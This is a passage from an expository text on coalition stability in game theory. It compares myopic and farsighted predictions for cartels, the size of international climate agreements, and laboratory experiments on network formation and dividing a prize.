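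| Benefits come only after several costly steps | No one starts | Players go ahead | None, unless joint moves or a longer horizon cover the steps |
| Seats given by fixed priorities | Stable matching | Top-trading-cycles matching, possibly others | Only where the two matchings coincide |

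## Games in which a coalition affects outsiders: cartels and climate agreements

Unlike two musicians who leave a trio, a firm that leaves a cartel cannot work out its gain without predicting what its former partners will do, because its profit depends on whether they keep working together. A country that leaves a climate agreement has the same problem. In these games, even a player who looks only one move ahead needs an assumption about the others, and that assumption can change the prediction as much as foresight does.

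### What a deviator expects the others to do

Analysts usually choose between two rules for what happens to the players a deviator leaves behind. Under the split-up rule, which the arrow diagrams used, each of them becomes a single player. Under the stay-together rule, they carry on as a smaller coalition. Coalitions that lose no members stay as they are under both rules. Both rules appear in work on pollution. Ray and Vohra (2001) point out in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* that Carraro and Siniscalco assume that the remaining coalitions do not change, while Chander and Tulkens assume that outsiders break up into single players.

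Von Neumann and Morgenstern's older approach values a coalition at what it could earn if everyone else acted to minimize its payoff. In their survey, Ray and Vohra object that a cartel has no reason to fear that its rivals will flood the market and drive all profits to zero, since that would hurt the rivals too.

All these rules fix the reaction in advance. A player with full foresight instead works out what the abandoned partners would do in their own interest.

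### A cartel of three firms

Suppose several firms sell the same product at the same unit cost c, and the price is A − bz when total output is z. Each independent seller chooses its output, taking the others' outputs as given. With m independent sellers, each earns

(A − c)² / [b(m + 1)²].

In units of (A − c)²/b, each seller's profit is 1/(m + 1)². A cartel counts as one seller, and its members share its profit equally.

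| Arrangement of three firms | Independent sellers | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| One cartel | 1 | 1/12 |
| A pair and one firm alone | 2 | 1/18 in the pair, 1/9 alone |
| Three separate firms | 3 | 1/16 |

A short-sighted member leaves the cartel if it expects the other two to stay together, because it would earn 1/9 instead of 1/12. If it expects them to split up, it stays, because it would earn only 1/16 by leaving. A farsighted member works out that the other two would split up, since each would earn 1/16 alone but only 1/18 in the pair. It therefore stays, and the cartel holds.

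Full foresight therefore agrees with the short-sighted prediction under the split-up rule and contradicts it under the stay-together rule. Under the stay-together rule, short-sighted firms cycle. One leaves the cartel to raise its profit from 1/12 to 1/9, the other two separate to raise theirs from 1/18 to 1/16 each, and then all three merge again to get 1/12 each. The core is empty, and the myopic stable set contains all five coalition structures. Under the split-up rule, the core and the myopic stable set both contain only the full cartel.

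With more firms, the split-up rule can give the wrong answer too. The table shows what happens when one firm leaves an industry-wide cartel.

| Firms | Profit of a cartel member | Profit of each remaining firm if they stay together | Profit of each firm if all separate | Leaver's profit with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/18 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/27 | 1/25 | 1/25 |
| 5 | 1/20 | 1/36 | 1/36 | 1/9 or 1/36 |
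| 6 | 1/24 | 1/45 | 1/49 | 1/9 |

In all four cases, a second exit would lead to a complete break-up, so the remaining firms need only compare the third and fourth columns. With three or four firms in the cartel, those left after one exit would earn more apart, so the cartel can hold. With five, the remaining firms are indifferent, and the prediction depends on how they settle the tie. With six, the five remaining firms earn more together than apart, so the sixth can leave and collect 1/9. The split-up rule predicts a stable cartel with six firms because it puts the leaver's profit at 1/49.

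### When short-sighted players have a stable outcome

*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* gives a condition under which such circles are not the only possibility, using the split-up rule. Take a group of k coalition structures that are everybody's k favourites, though people may rank them differently. The group is "effective" if, for any two structures π and π′ in it, π contains a coalition that does not exist in π′ and whose members are all in different coalitions in π′ and prefer π. When an effective group exists, it is exactly the core.

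Suppose a village can support one café, which either Ann and Bo or Cy and Dee could run together. All four prefer these two arrangements to any other, and each pair would rather be the owners. Both arrangements are in the core, because switching from one to the other would make the current owners worse off, and switching to anything else would make everyone worse off.

The proof is short. From any structure outside the group of favourites, all the players together would gain by moving to one inside it. If some players want to move from a favourite π to another favourite π′, the move would break up a coalition in π whose members all prefer π to π′. Under the rule for untouched coalitions, that coalition can break up only if one of its members takes part in the move, and none of them wants to.

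If the condition holds, the core stays the same when deviators consider other ways their abandoned partners might regroup. Without it, the core can depend on the rule for how abandoned partners regroup. Suppose Ann works with Bo and Cy works with Dee. Ann and Cy would rather have Ann with Cy and Bo with Dee, while Bo and Dee prefer things as they are. All four rank these two arrangements above any other. Ann and Cy leave their partners if they expect Bo and Dee to team up, but stay if they expect Bo and Dee to end up alone, because they like that arrangement less than the present one.

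Whether deviators are optimistic or pessimistic about how others will react stops mattering when players care first about their own coalition and use the arrangement of the others only to break ties. The paper proves that, under either assumption, these games have the same closed cycles as the corresponding game without externalities. An analyst can then ignore the externality and use conditions such as the top-coalition property. The cartel game falls outside this result because a firm's share of the full cartel's profit, 1/12, lies between the 1/9 and 1/16 it can earn by selling alone, depending on what the others do.

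### A climate agreement among n countries

In a climate agreement, outsiders benefit from the members' emission cuts. Suppose each of n identical countries gains 1 from every unit of emissions that any country cuts, and pays q²/2 to cut q units itself. A country acting alone maximizes q − q²/2, so it cuts 1 unit. If s countries sign an agreement to maximize their joint payoff, each counts the benefit of its cuts to all s members, so it maximizes sq − q²/2 and cuts s units.

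The world then cuts s² + (n − s) units in total, and the payoffs are

signatory: n + s²/2 − s

outsider: n + s² − s − 1/2.

An outsider always does better than a signatory when s is at least 2, because it enjoys the same air at a lower cost.

Researchers usually test such agreements with two conditions that d'Aspremont and colleagues devised for cartels in 1983. An agreement is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Both tests look one move ahead and use the stay-together rule. A country that leaves a group of s becomes an outsider to a group of s − 1, so its gain is

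[n + (s − 1)² − (s − 1) − 1/2] − [n + s²/2 − s] = (s − 1)(s − 3)/2.

A member gains by leaving whenever there are more than three signatories, so short-sighted countries can sustain an agreement of at most three. At exactly three, a member is indifferent between staying and leaving. Agreements of two and three countries pass both tests, since no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

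A country with foresight asks whether the remaining members would stay after it left. To answer this, the analyst works upwards from small agreements. Suppose that t is the largest size below s that holds together. If a member leaves a group of s, others follow until t remain, and every leaver is then an outsider to a group of t. The group of s holds if

n + s²/2 − s ≥ n + t² − t − 1/2, which simplifies to (s − 1)² ≥ 2t(t − 1).

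A single country trivially holds, and so does a pair. For s = 3 and t = 2, both sides are 4, so three countries hold if members stay when indifferent. For s = 4 and t = 3, the left side is 9 and the right side is 12, so four do not hold. Five do, because the left side rises to 16 while the right side stays at 12. Continuing in this way, the sizes that hold are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18 and so on. The table shows the calculation for ten countries.

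| Signatories | Payoff from staying | Leaver's payoff if the rest stay | Size at which the rest settle | Leaver's payoff with foresight | Holds with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 2 | 11.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 3 | 15.5 | No |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 3 | 15.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 22 | 29.5 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 7 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 5 | 29.5 | Yes |
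| 9 | 41.5 | 65.5 | 8 | 65.5 | No |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 8 | 65.5 | No |

With ten countries, the largest agreement therefore has three members if countries look one move ahead and eight if they have full foresight. A member of the group of eight stays because its exit would lead two more countries to leave. If it looked only two moves ahead, it would foresee just one of those further exits, expect a payoff of 39.5 as an outsider to a group of six, and leave.

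The smaller agreements of three and five also hold with foresight, since no member wants to leave. But outsiders could gain by joining as a group. If three outsiders together join an agreement of five, each one's payoff rises from 29.5 to 34. The same reasoning applies to every step up the list of sizes, because the inequality that makes leaving the larger group unprofitable also means that newcomers do not lose by joining it. With ten countries, the list ends at eight, because the next size is 12.

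| Agreement among ten countries | Total emissions cut | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 95 |
| Three signatories | 16 | 143 |
| Eight signatories | 66 | 403 |
| All ten | 100 | 500 |

Under the split-up rule, even short-sighted countries would sustain an agreement of all ten, because a country that left would expect a payoff of 9.5 instead of 50. Short-sighted reasoning therefore predicts an agreement of either three or ten countries, depending on the rule, and foresight predicts a size in between. For any number of countries, the largest agreement that foresight sustains includes at least 70% of them.

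The exact sizes depend on what indifferent countries do, however. If they leave, a coalition of three is no longer stable, which changes every later step. The list of stable sizes becomes 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 14 and so on, and the answers for ten countries become two and nine.

### Comparison with published results

Models with short-sighted countries commonly predict that stable agreements are small. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two models that agreements no third party can enforce achieve little when many countries share a resource. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the main model in this literature and found that, with five or more countries, a stable agreement has two, three or four signatories, who are only slightly better off than they would be at the agreement size that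 is worst for them. In the ten-country example, each signatory gets 11.5 in an agreement of three and 50 in an agreement of all ten.

Foresight enlarges agreements in these models too. *International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2018) assumes that countries anticipate how the remaining members would react to a withdrawal. Their companion article on coordinated action under foresight lets groups of countries join or leave together, and the agreements can still be much larger than in some earlier models. But *Dynamic Effects on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (de Zeeuw, 2008) found that when emissions adjust over time, large farsighted agreements are stable only if the costs of emissions are small compared with the costs of cutting them.

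Ray and Vohra's 2001 article uses the same payoffs as the example, but allows several agreements at once. A country proposes an agreement, which forms if every invited country accepts. Its members then leave the negotiations for good, and the remaining countries continue negotiating. Every country correctly predicts what the countries still negotiating will do. All n countries sign a single agreement only when n is 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and so on.

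The list has 13 where the earlier calculation has 12, because outsiders can now cooperate with each other. Suppose one of 12 countries stays out. In both models, eight of the others end up in one agreement. If the remaining three act alone, they cut 3 units in total, and the country that stayed out gets 67.5, less than the 72 it would get in an agreement of all 12. But if those three form their own agreement, they cut 9 units, which raises the lone country's payoff to 73.5, so it does better by staying out.

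With ten countries, the model predicts one agreement of eight countries and another of two. Each country in the pair gets 66, slightly more than the 65.5 it would get if the two stayed separate outsiders. More generally, when the countries do not all sign one agreement, the largest agreement includes more than half of them, and 100 countries never form more than seven groups.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that countries cannot renegotiate. Once the agreements of eight and two exist, all ten countries could gain 80 in total by cooperating fully. The eight could pay the pair enough to keep them at 66 each and still have 46 each instead of 36. Ray and Vohra point out that such payments can't prevent the problem beforehand, because every country would like to be the one that others pay to join. The payments could work afterwards, but the assumption that a coalition never expands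 rules them out.

In their survey, Ray and Vohra use a three-player example to consider what happens when countries can renegotiate. If one player leaves the agreement, the other two might disband for a while to bring everyone back on equal terms, in which case nobody gains by leaving. Or they might lose too much by disbanding and instead offer the leaver extra to return. The players then reach full cooperation, but the reward goes to whoever left first. If the new deal is only temporary, another player can leave to claim the same reward, and full cooperation may never last.

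The example also assumes identical countries and a benefit that rises in a straight line with total cuts. Because of the straight-line benefit, outsiders cut 1 unit whatever the signatories do. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* cites a discouraging result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw. When countries differ, large stable agreements can form, but only if they include countries that benefit a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution, and these countries contribute little to the cuts.

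### Making departures costly

Countries may be able to make the split-up rule a clause of the treaty, so that the treaty lapses as soon as anyone leaves. A country that left the group of ten would then get 9.5 instead of 50. But the other nine would get 41.5 each by continuing to cooperate and 9.5 by letting the treaty lapse, so a farsighted leaver would expect them to ignore the clause unless something forced them to apply it.

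Sometimes the remaining members really would stop contributing if one left. Suppose each player can make one contribution, which costs them 2.5 and gives every player 1. Members of a group of three each gain 0.5 by contributing, but members of a group of two would each lose 0.5. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop, so the leaver loses 0.5. A player who leaves a group of four gains, because the other three go on contributing. The only stable agreement therefore has three members, the smallest number that can benefit from contributing.

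*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment on a game of this kind. In some sessions, members could break their promise to contribute and had to pay for an inspector who could fine them. This made cooperation more expensive, so a group had to be larger to benefit its members. Theory therefore predicted more contributions, but there were fewer. Groups formed less often when they needed more members, and a significant number of members broke their promises even though keeping them paid better. When the rules required everybody to join for an agreement to take effect, groups formed more often and average contributions rose significantly.

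Another option is to charge a country for leaving. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* models countries joining or leaving an agreement step by step, according to their interests. The process ends either at a stable agreement or in a repeating cycle, and the members of a stable agreement share its gains according to what each added during the process. In the paper's example, a cost of leaving can lead to a larger stable agreement.

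A fee affects farsighted countries less predictably. The table shows the earlier calculation for ten countries, where each country that leaves pays the fee once.

| Fee for leaving | Largest agreement, one move ahead | Largest agreement, full foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 7 | 9 |

With a fee of 5, all ten farsighted countries stay in the agreement, because if one left, two more would follow and the agreement would shrink to seven. The first to leave would get 51.5 − 5 = 46.5, less than the 50 it gets by staying. With a fee of 15, the other nine would stay, so one country leaves and gets 81.5 − 15 = 66.5. For short-sighted countries, a higher fee never makes the largest agreement smaller.

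In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) studies agreements that can contain earlier ones, as when two regional carbon markets link up. Everyone involved must consent to a new agreement, and its members share the gain relative to the situation just before they signed. If an agreement ends, every larger agreement built on it ends too. Players foresee the whole process and discount later payoffs.

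In this model, a global agreement lasts once it exists, no matter how patient the countries are, even if a single member can end it. If one of the ten countries ends the agreement, it ends for everybody, so the other nine cannot simply carry on as they do under the stay-together rule, though they could sign a new one. But any available termination leads to a situation that the same countries could already have brought about before signing, and a country that preferred that route would not have signed.

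Reaching a global agreement is harder. Heitzig proves that countries reach one if there are only three of them or if they are impatient enough. However patient they are, they also reach one if no country's stake in how the gains are divided exceeds its share of the gain from full cooperation. Otherwise, a country that does well under the present arrangement may refuse to sign until the starting point for sharing is even better for it, and which country refuses can change over time. Patient countries lose little by waiting for a better division. Heitzig shows that they cannot keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever on a fixed schedule, but whether they can do so at random is an open question.

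## Testing the models in experiments on forming links

Real cartels and treaties reveal little about how far ahead their members look, because outsiders seldom know what each member would earn under every possible arrangement. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets those earnings. Several experiments have compared short-sighted and farsighted models using games in which players form networks by adding and cutting links.

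### Choosing payoffs that separate the models

An experiment can distinguish between two models only if they predict different networks. For example, if every group of players has a top coalition, short-sighted and farsighted players should reach the same outcome, so reaching it doesn't show how far ahead the subjects were thinking. Experimenters therefore work out each model's prediction first and adjust the payoffs until the predictions differ.

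The network that subjects start with also affects what an experiment can show. If three subjects in the villages game start with no roads and build all three, they have shown foresight, since short-sighted villages would never build the first one. If they start with all three roads and keep them, the result doesn't distinguish the models, because both predict it. To learn which networks last, the experimenter needs a network that is stable under one model and unstable under the other, and has to see what people do once it is in place.

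The farsighted network should also have no other attraction. Subjects may choose a network because it pays everyone equally or has the highest total payoff, without looking ahead.

### Two games that differ in one unstable network

*Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games* (Teteryatnikova and Tremewan, 2019) compares two three-player games. The table shows the points each player earned per second.

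| Network | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 30 for each linked player, 6 for the outsider | The same |
| Two links | 32 in the middle, 17 at each end | 18 in the middle, 24 at each end |
| Three links (complete) | 22 each | The same |

Each of these networks paid 66 in total, so they were equally efficient. The empty network paid very little so that players would avoid it.

In Game I, a linked player immediately gains by adding a link to the outsider (30 to 32), and the two end players then gain by linking to each other (17 to 22), so short-sighted players finish with the complete network. In Game II, a player in the complete network gains by cutting a link (22 to 24), and the player left in the middle then gains by cutting another (18 to 30), so short-sighted players finish with one link.

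Farsighted players in Game I can also stay with one link, because they foresee that a second link would soon lead to a third, leaving them with 22 instead of 30. In Game II, a farsighted player who cuts a link in the complete network takes a risk. The player in the middle will probably cut one of the two remaining links, and the first player then gets either 30 or 6, depending on which link is cut. The farsighted stable set assumes hopeful players, so it excludes the complete network. Models that assume cautious players, as Chwe's test does, include it.

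| Model | Stable in Game I | Stable in Game II |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Complete | One link |
| Farsighted stable set | One link, complete | One link |
| Cautious farsighted | One link, complete | One link, complete |

Subgame-perfect equilibrium would not have been a useful benchmark, because it allows almost any outcome here. In Game II, for example, the two-link network can last for 29 of the 30 payments if the others link to each other to punish a middle player who cuts a link. Cutting a link just before the end would earn that player 30 and then 6, while waiting would earn 18 and then 30.

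The experiment had 144 subjects, half in each game, who played 20 rounds of 30 seconds. They offered a link by clicking on another player and could withdraw it at any time. The computer recorded a payment every second, picked the starting network at random and put people in new groups after each round. (Subjects received the money from one randomly chosen round.)

| Network | Game I: chance of surviving to the next payment | Game I: lasted 15 payments or more | Game II: chance of surviving to the next payment | Game II: lasted 15 payments or more |
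|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 33% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| One link | 68% | 4% | 89% | 16% |
| Two links | 45% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Complete | 92% | 19% | 79% | 9% |

The two-link network hardly ever lasted, but changing only its payoffs reversed which of the other two networks lasted longer. In both games, the network that short-sighted players would keep lasted longest. But the networks that only farsighted players would keep lasted much longer than the two-link networks, and in some groups they lasted a whole round.

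Caution also turned out to be sensible. In Game II, when play went from the complete network to two links and then to one, the player who made the first cut ended up linked in only 45% of cases. That player got 30 if linked and 6 otherwise, an average of about 17, which is less than the 22 they gave up.

### How long a network must last to count as stable

In theory, a stable network is permanent, but people make mistakes and get bored, so experimenters have to decide how likely a network must be to last before they call it stable. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan call a network stable relative to a threshold if its probability of surviving to the next payment is above that threshold. They count a network as passing when they can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that this probability is at or below the threshold.

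| Threshold | Networks that pass | Models that predict exactly these |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 56% | One link and complete, in both games | Two cautious farsighted models |
| 56% to 70% | Complete in both games, one link in Game II | None |
| 70% to 84% | Complete in Game I, one link in Game II | Short-sighted models |
| 84% to 87% | Complete in Game I | None |
| Above 87% | None | None |

Which models predict better therefore depends on the threshold. The cautious models are exactly right only in a narrow range of low thresholds. A network with a constant 50% chance of surviving each second lasts two seconds on average, compared with over 12 seconds at 92%. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan recommend short-sighted models for predicting the most durable networks and cautious farsighted models for listing every network that might last. This advice is reasonable if the analyst chooses the purpose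 before seeing the data.

The network version of Chwe's test is also a cautious model, but it fails even at the lowest threshold because it also includes the two-link networks in Game II. The two cautious models that succeed define a farsighted path more strictly. One counts the payoffs that players receive along the way, and the other requires both players who add a link to gain.

Results also differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Subjects played only within their own pool of nine, and in Game I the survival chance of a one-link network ranged from 40% in one pool to 91% in two others. Evidently only some pools learned to leave a good pair alone.

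### Groups that reached the farsighted network and then left it

The stable networks in Teteryatnikova and Tremewan's experiment are at most two moves apart, so it cannot separate short foresight from full foresight. Kirchsteiger and colleagues used groups of four players, who can form 64 networks. Their 72 groups started with no links. At each stage the computer picked one possible link at random, and the two players involved decided whether to add it or, if it already existed, to cut it. Play stopped when all four players were satisfied. After stage 25, there was also a 20% chance at each stage that play would stop. Each group played three times and was paid only for the final network each time.

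Short-sighted players would not have added a link in any of the three treatments. Farsighted players were predicted to form a pairwise stable network in which everyone earned more. This network differed between treatments.

| Treatment | Farsighted prediction | Equal pay | Some players could gain by changing several links together | Shortest farsighted path out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All six links | Yes | No | None |
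| Trio | Three players all linked, one left out | No | Yes | Three moves |
| Line | Four players in a row | No | No | Two moves |

Each possible explanation of behaviour then implied its own pattern of results.

- If people are short-sighted, the empty network should be the most common outcome in every treatment.
- If they have full foresight, the farsighted network should be.
- If they mind unequal pay, the farsighted network should do better in the complete treatment than in the other two.
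- If they plan joint moves, it should do worst in the trio treatment.
- If they look only a few moves ahead, it should do worst in the line treatment.

The table adds up all three repetitions.

| Treatment | Games played | Ended in the farsighted network | Ended with no links | Ended elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 108 | 60% | 19% | 20% |
| Trio | 54 | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Line | 54 | 19% | 48% | 33% |

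By the third repetition, about 70% of groups in the complete and trio treatments reached the farsighted network. Short-sighted players would not have reached it, and players with full foresight would have reached it just as often in the line treatment, so Kirchsteiger and colleagues reject both extremes. Unequal pay cannot explain the results either, since the trio is as unequal as the line. Nor can joint moves, since only the trio is vulnerable to them. Of the explanations considered, only foresight of a few moves fits.

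Suppose the players are linked in a line in the order A, B, C, D, and those in the middle earn about half as much as those at the ends. If B cuts the link to C, two pairs remain. If A then links to C, the order becomes B, A, C, D, with B at an end. A player with full foresight would expect further moves to bring B back to the middle. A player who sees only two moves ahead makes the cut, and the group can then return to having no links.

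Groups in this treatment reached a line 42 times and left it 32 times. About two thirds of the departures were cuts like B's. Disagreement over who should take the middle positions does not explain this on its own, because it would have made lines hard to form in the first place.

Groups also left the trio, in 26 of the 55 cases where they reached it, and 24 of those departures were the first step of the three-move path. But the network they moved to offered few ways onward, and about half of the next moves led back to a trio. So how well a network will hold depends on where players can go after the first step, as well as on the length of the shortest way out.

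Individual choices show a similar pattern. Among choices that changed the network, a horizon of one accounted for about 60% in the middle part of the game. Allowing a horizon of two added about 15 percentage points and a horizon of three another 10, while longer horizons added very little. A single horizon describes each subject's behavior less well. When Kirchsteiger and colleagues assigned each subject a fixed horizon, more than a third of all choices still contradicted it.

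The evidence for short foresight comes from ruling out the alternatives, which is weaker than evidence from treatments that differ in only one way. The three treatments differ in several payoffs at once, so some other difference could have made the line network hard to keep. Similar behaviour in other experiments makes that explanation less likely.

### Six players, and a game with no stable network

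Carrillo and Gaduh (2012), in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, had 96 students play in groups of six, which can form 32,768 different networks. Each link cost both of its members 15, and each player received a benefit that depended on how many people they were connected to, directly or through others.

In one treatment, the first link loses money, because the two linked players each earn 10 − 15 = −5. When five players are linked in a row, the two at the ends each earn 38 − 15 = 23 and the three in between each earn 38 − 30 = 8. To reach this row, players have to make at least three moves that lose them money at the time. Of the 32 groups, 14 ended in the row and none ended with no links. People can therefore get past early losses even when many networks are possible. But the row was also pairwise stable, so the treatment does not show whether people needed foresight to stay there.

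Another treatment had no pairwise stable network, much like the circular game with Ann, Bo and Cy. The short-sighted model predicts a closed cycle of networks, and 66% of the groups were in that cycle when play ended. Only 22% had kept the same network for the last three turns, compared with 53% to 63% in the treatments with a stable network. The arrow diagrams therefore roughly predicted which networks groups would move among, as well as where they would stop. The published version of the study, *Dynamics and stability of social and economic networks* (Carrillo and Gaduh, 2021), reaches the same two conclusions with a stricter test, which adds Nash stability to pairwise stability.

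The two remaining treatments show that a short-sighted prediction can also fail because people look slightly further ahead. In one, the only stable network was three pairs, in which everyone earned 14, and 47% of groups ended there. In the other, it was two trios, in which the middle player earned 6 and the players at the ends earned 21, and only 31% of groups ended there. Cutting a link immediately lowers a middle player's earnings from 6 to 4, so a short-sighted player would keep both links. But someone who looks two moves ahead may hope to rejoin at an end, as B does in the line.

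Carrillo and Gaduh also tried two definitions of a settled network, and each has a bias. The first counts networks that did not change in the last three turns, including some that survived only because the computer did not pair up the right people. The second counts only networks that everyone approved, or that the last objector could not or would not change. It leaves out cases in which someone withheld approval in the hope that another player would make a mistake. In the treatment with early losses, 63% of groups settled under the first definition and only 9% under the second.

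### Moving before somebody else does

Dekel (2023), in *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior*, tested what players expect to happen if they do nothing. Models that use farsighted paths assume that the present outcome would then last. Dekel's 120 participants played in groups of four under rules much like those of Kirchsteiger and colleagues, except that one player could add a link without the other's consent.

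| Network | Payoffs | Who would end there |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 20 each | Short-sighted players |
| Ring of four | 30 each | Farsighted players who assume the present network would otherwise last |
| All links but one | 50 for the two unlinked players, 25 for the others | Farsighted players who expect others to move |
| Complete | 40 each | Farsighted players who expect others to move |

The complete network forms only if a player earning 50 adds the last link and drops to 40. Nobody would do this on a farsighted path, because 50 is the highest payoff in the game. But a player who expects the others to break up the network anyway may accept 40 to avoid earning even less.

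Players ended 114 of the 120 rounds by unanimous agreement, and 87% of those rounds ended in the complete network. About 9% ended in the ring and 2% in the two pairs. Dekel concludes that people consider the consequences of not acting as well as those of acting. This evidence is harder to interpret than Teteryatnikova and Tremewan's, because the complete network also pays everyone equally and has the highest total, 160. Dekel points out that players earning 50 voted to stop there 74% of the time, which people who wanted equal pay would not have done. A preference for equality is therefore an unlikely explanation, but players earning 25 could still have refused to stop until the others gave way.

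Dekel also measured foresight separately. Before the network game, participants answered ten questions about a game in which two players take turns adding one, two or three tokens to a basket, and whoever adds the fifteenth wins. A player who brings the total to 11 is sure to win, because the opponent can then reach only 12, 13 or 14, and the player can reach 15 from any of these. The instructions told participants that the opponent never misses a chance to win, so their answers did not depend on guesses about the opponent's ability.

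Players were about one percentage point less likely to make a short-sighted move in the network game for each additional correct answer on the test. Groups of only high scorers also reached their final network two to seven stages sooner than groups with a wide spread of scores. The first effect is small, but a test like this gives analysts some basis for deciding which players to treat as farsighted when they model mixed groups.

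### What can pass for foresight, or for the lack of it

The way an experimenter pays people changes what a farsighted person should do. When only the final network counts, players lose no money by passing through bad networks on the way to a better one, as they did in Carrillo and Gaduh's experiment. When players are paid every second, passing through a bad network reduces their earnings. Continuous pay also makes some short-sighted moves sensible. In Game I, a linked player who adds a second link just before the last payment earns 32 instead of 30, and the others have no time to respond.

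An uncertain ending has a similar effect. In Carrillo and Gaduh's experiment, 74% of choices in the first six turns served the player's immediate interest. The share rose to 82% in the next six turns and 89% in the six after that, when any turn could be the last. A person with full foresight would also start to protect the present payoff once the game might stop at any moment, so an experimenter who looked only at late choices would underestimate how far ahead people can see.

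Subjects' preference for fairness can bias a test for or against a model. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan checked for this by comparing the complete network, which splits the points equally, across their two games. If subjects had kept it because it was equal, it would have survived more often than the theory implies. But when it was the short-sighted prediction, it survived only about three percentage points more often than the very unequal one-link network did when that was the short-sighted prediction.

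In the trio treatment, fairness affected how people played but not the network they ended up with. The player left out of the trio said in 80% of cases that they wanted to change the network, which kept the game going, but when the computer offered them a new link, they refused it in 75% of cases. Kirchsteiger and colleagues suggest that these players were punishing the others by forcing them to play useless extra rounds.

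Practice matters because people need time to see the consequences of a move. In Game I, the survival chance of a one-link network rose from 63% in the first ten rounds to 74% in the last ten, while that of the complete network rose only from 89% to 94%. A shorter experiment would have made foresight look rarer than it is. The same is true of Kirchsteiger and colleagues' experiment, where the gap between the line treatment and the others was not statistically significant in the first repetition. But their groups stayed together for all three repetitions, so players may have been learning about their partners as well as the game. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan avoided this by changing the groups every round.

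Full foresight is easiest in small groups, since three people can form only eight networks and subjects can see all the payoffs on a sheet of paper. If people fail to look far ahead there, as in the line treatment, they are unlikely to do better in a large organisation. Success in a small group is weaker evidence about large ones, because the number of networks grows so quickly with group size. A player who looks only one or two moves ahead needs to know only about networks close to the present one, however many people are involved.

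## Testing the models in experiments on dividing a prize

A player who looks two moves ahead can solve the 20-35-45 game, so it tests whether people use foresight when the calculation is easy. Jandoc and Juarez had 132 students at the University of Hawaii play it in 11 sessions. Each session had 14 or 15 games, the first two of them unpaid practice. Before every game, the students moved to new groups of three and drew new powers. The students played 536 paid games in total, nearly all for a prize of $5.

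The screen listed what each possible coalition would pay if it became the final one. Students could therefore see the immediate gain from forming a pair, but had to work out for themselves that the stronger member could then exclude the weaker.

### How the games ended

Every game would end in the grand coalition if players had full foresight, whereas one player would end up with the whole prize if they were short-sighted. In the first few paid games, at least half of the groups ended with one player holding the whole prize. The grand coalition formed in about 30% of the early games (the third to the eighth) and about 40% of the later ones, a statistically significant rise. By the end of the sessions, it formed about half of the time.

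The table shows how the first proposer in each game opened, and what that player earned on average after each opening.

| First proposer | Proposal | Share of that player's proposals | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Grand coalition | 60% | $0.64 |
| 20 | Pair with 35 | 34% | $0.42 |
| 20 | Pair with 45 | 6% | $0.12 |
| 35 | Grand coalition | 20% | $1.80 |
| 35 | Pair with 20 | 73% | $2.84 |
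| 35 | Pair with 45 | 7% | $0 |
| 45 | Grand coalition | 33% | $1.40 |
| 45 | Pair with 20 | 40% | $2.62 |
| 45 | Pair with 35 | 27% | $2.49 |

Player 20's proposals changed most with practice. In the early games, 48% were for a pair with player 35 and 41% were for the grand coalition. In the later games, the figures were 21% and 76%. Proposing the pair often hurt player 20, because when the proposal passed, player 35 ended up alone 79% of the time.

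Proposing the grand coalition did not make player 20 safe, because the game ended there only if everybody accepted. When player 20 opened with that proposal, the group stayed together in just 57% of games.

The next table shows what happened when a stronger player invited a weaker one. The last column repeats the thresholds from the level-k calculation, which assumed that a refusal always leads to the grand coalition.

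| Invitation | Accepted | Pair lasted, if accepted | Needed to make accepting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 invites 20 | 39% | 30% | 55% |
| 45 invites 20 | 39% | 25% | 65% |
| 45 invites 35 | 35% | 12% | 80% |

The level-k model with a random level-0 rule does well on the first row, where it predicts an acceptance rate of 38% to 50%. But it also predicts that level-1 players 20 will refuse player 45, and just as many accepted, so its success on the first row may be a coincidence.

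Accepting was usually a mistake. A player 20 who accepted 35's invitation earned $0.55 on average (30% of $1.82), while one who refused earned about $0.77. In the later games the gap nearly closed, to $0.71 and $0.72, because more of the stronger players kept their partners, but these later figures come from only about 20 pairs.

It is not clear why any player 35 would keep a partner and give up $1.82. Some may have thought it fair, and others may have hoped that people would treat them the same way when they drew a low power. Jandoc and Juarez point out that joining a stronger player resembles a trust game, and they leave the roles of reciprocity and error to later studies.

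### How a few short-sighted players change what is best for the others

Player 35's favourite opening was a good one. If player 20 accepted, player 35 earned $4.45 on average, and if player 20 refused, $1.82. When player 20 accepts with probability a, the invitation is therefore worth

4.45a + 1.82(1 − a),

compared with $1.80 for proposing the grand coalition. A refusal cost player 35 nothing, so inviting player 20 was the better choice for any a above zero. Even if a refusal had left player 35 with only $1.50, the invitation would have paid whenever more than 10% of players 20 accepted.

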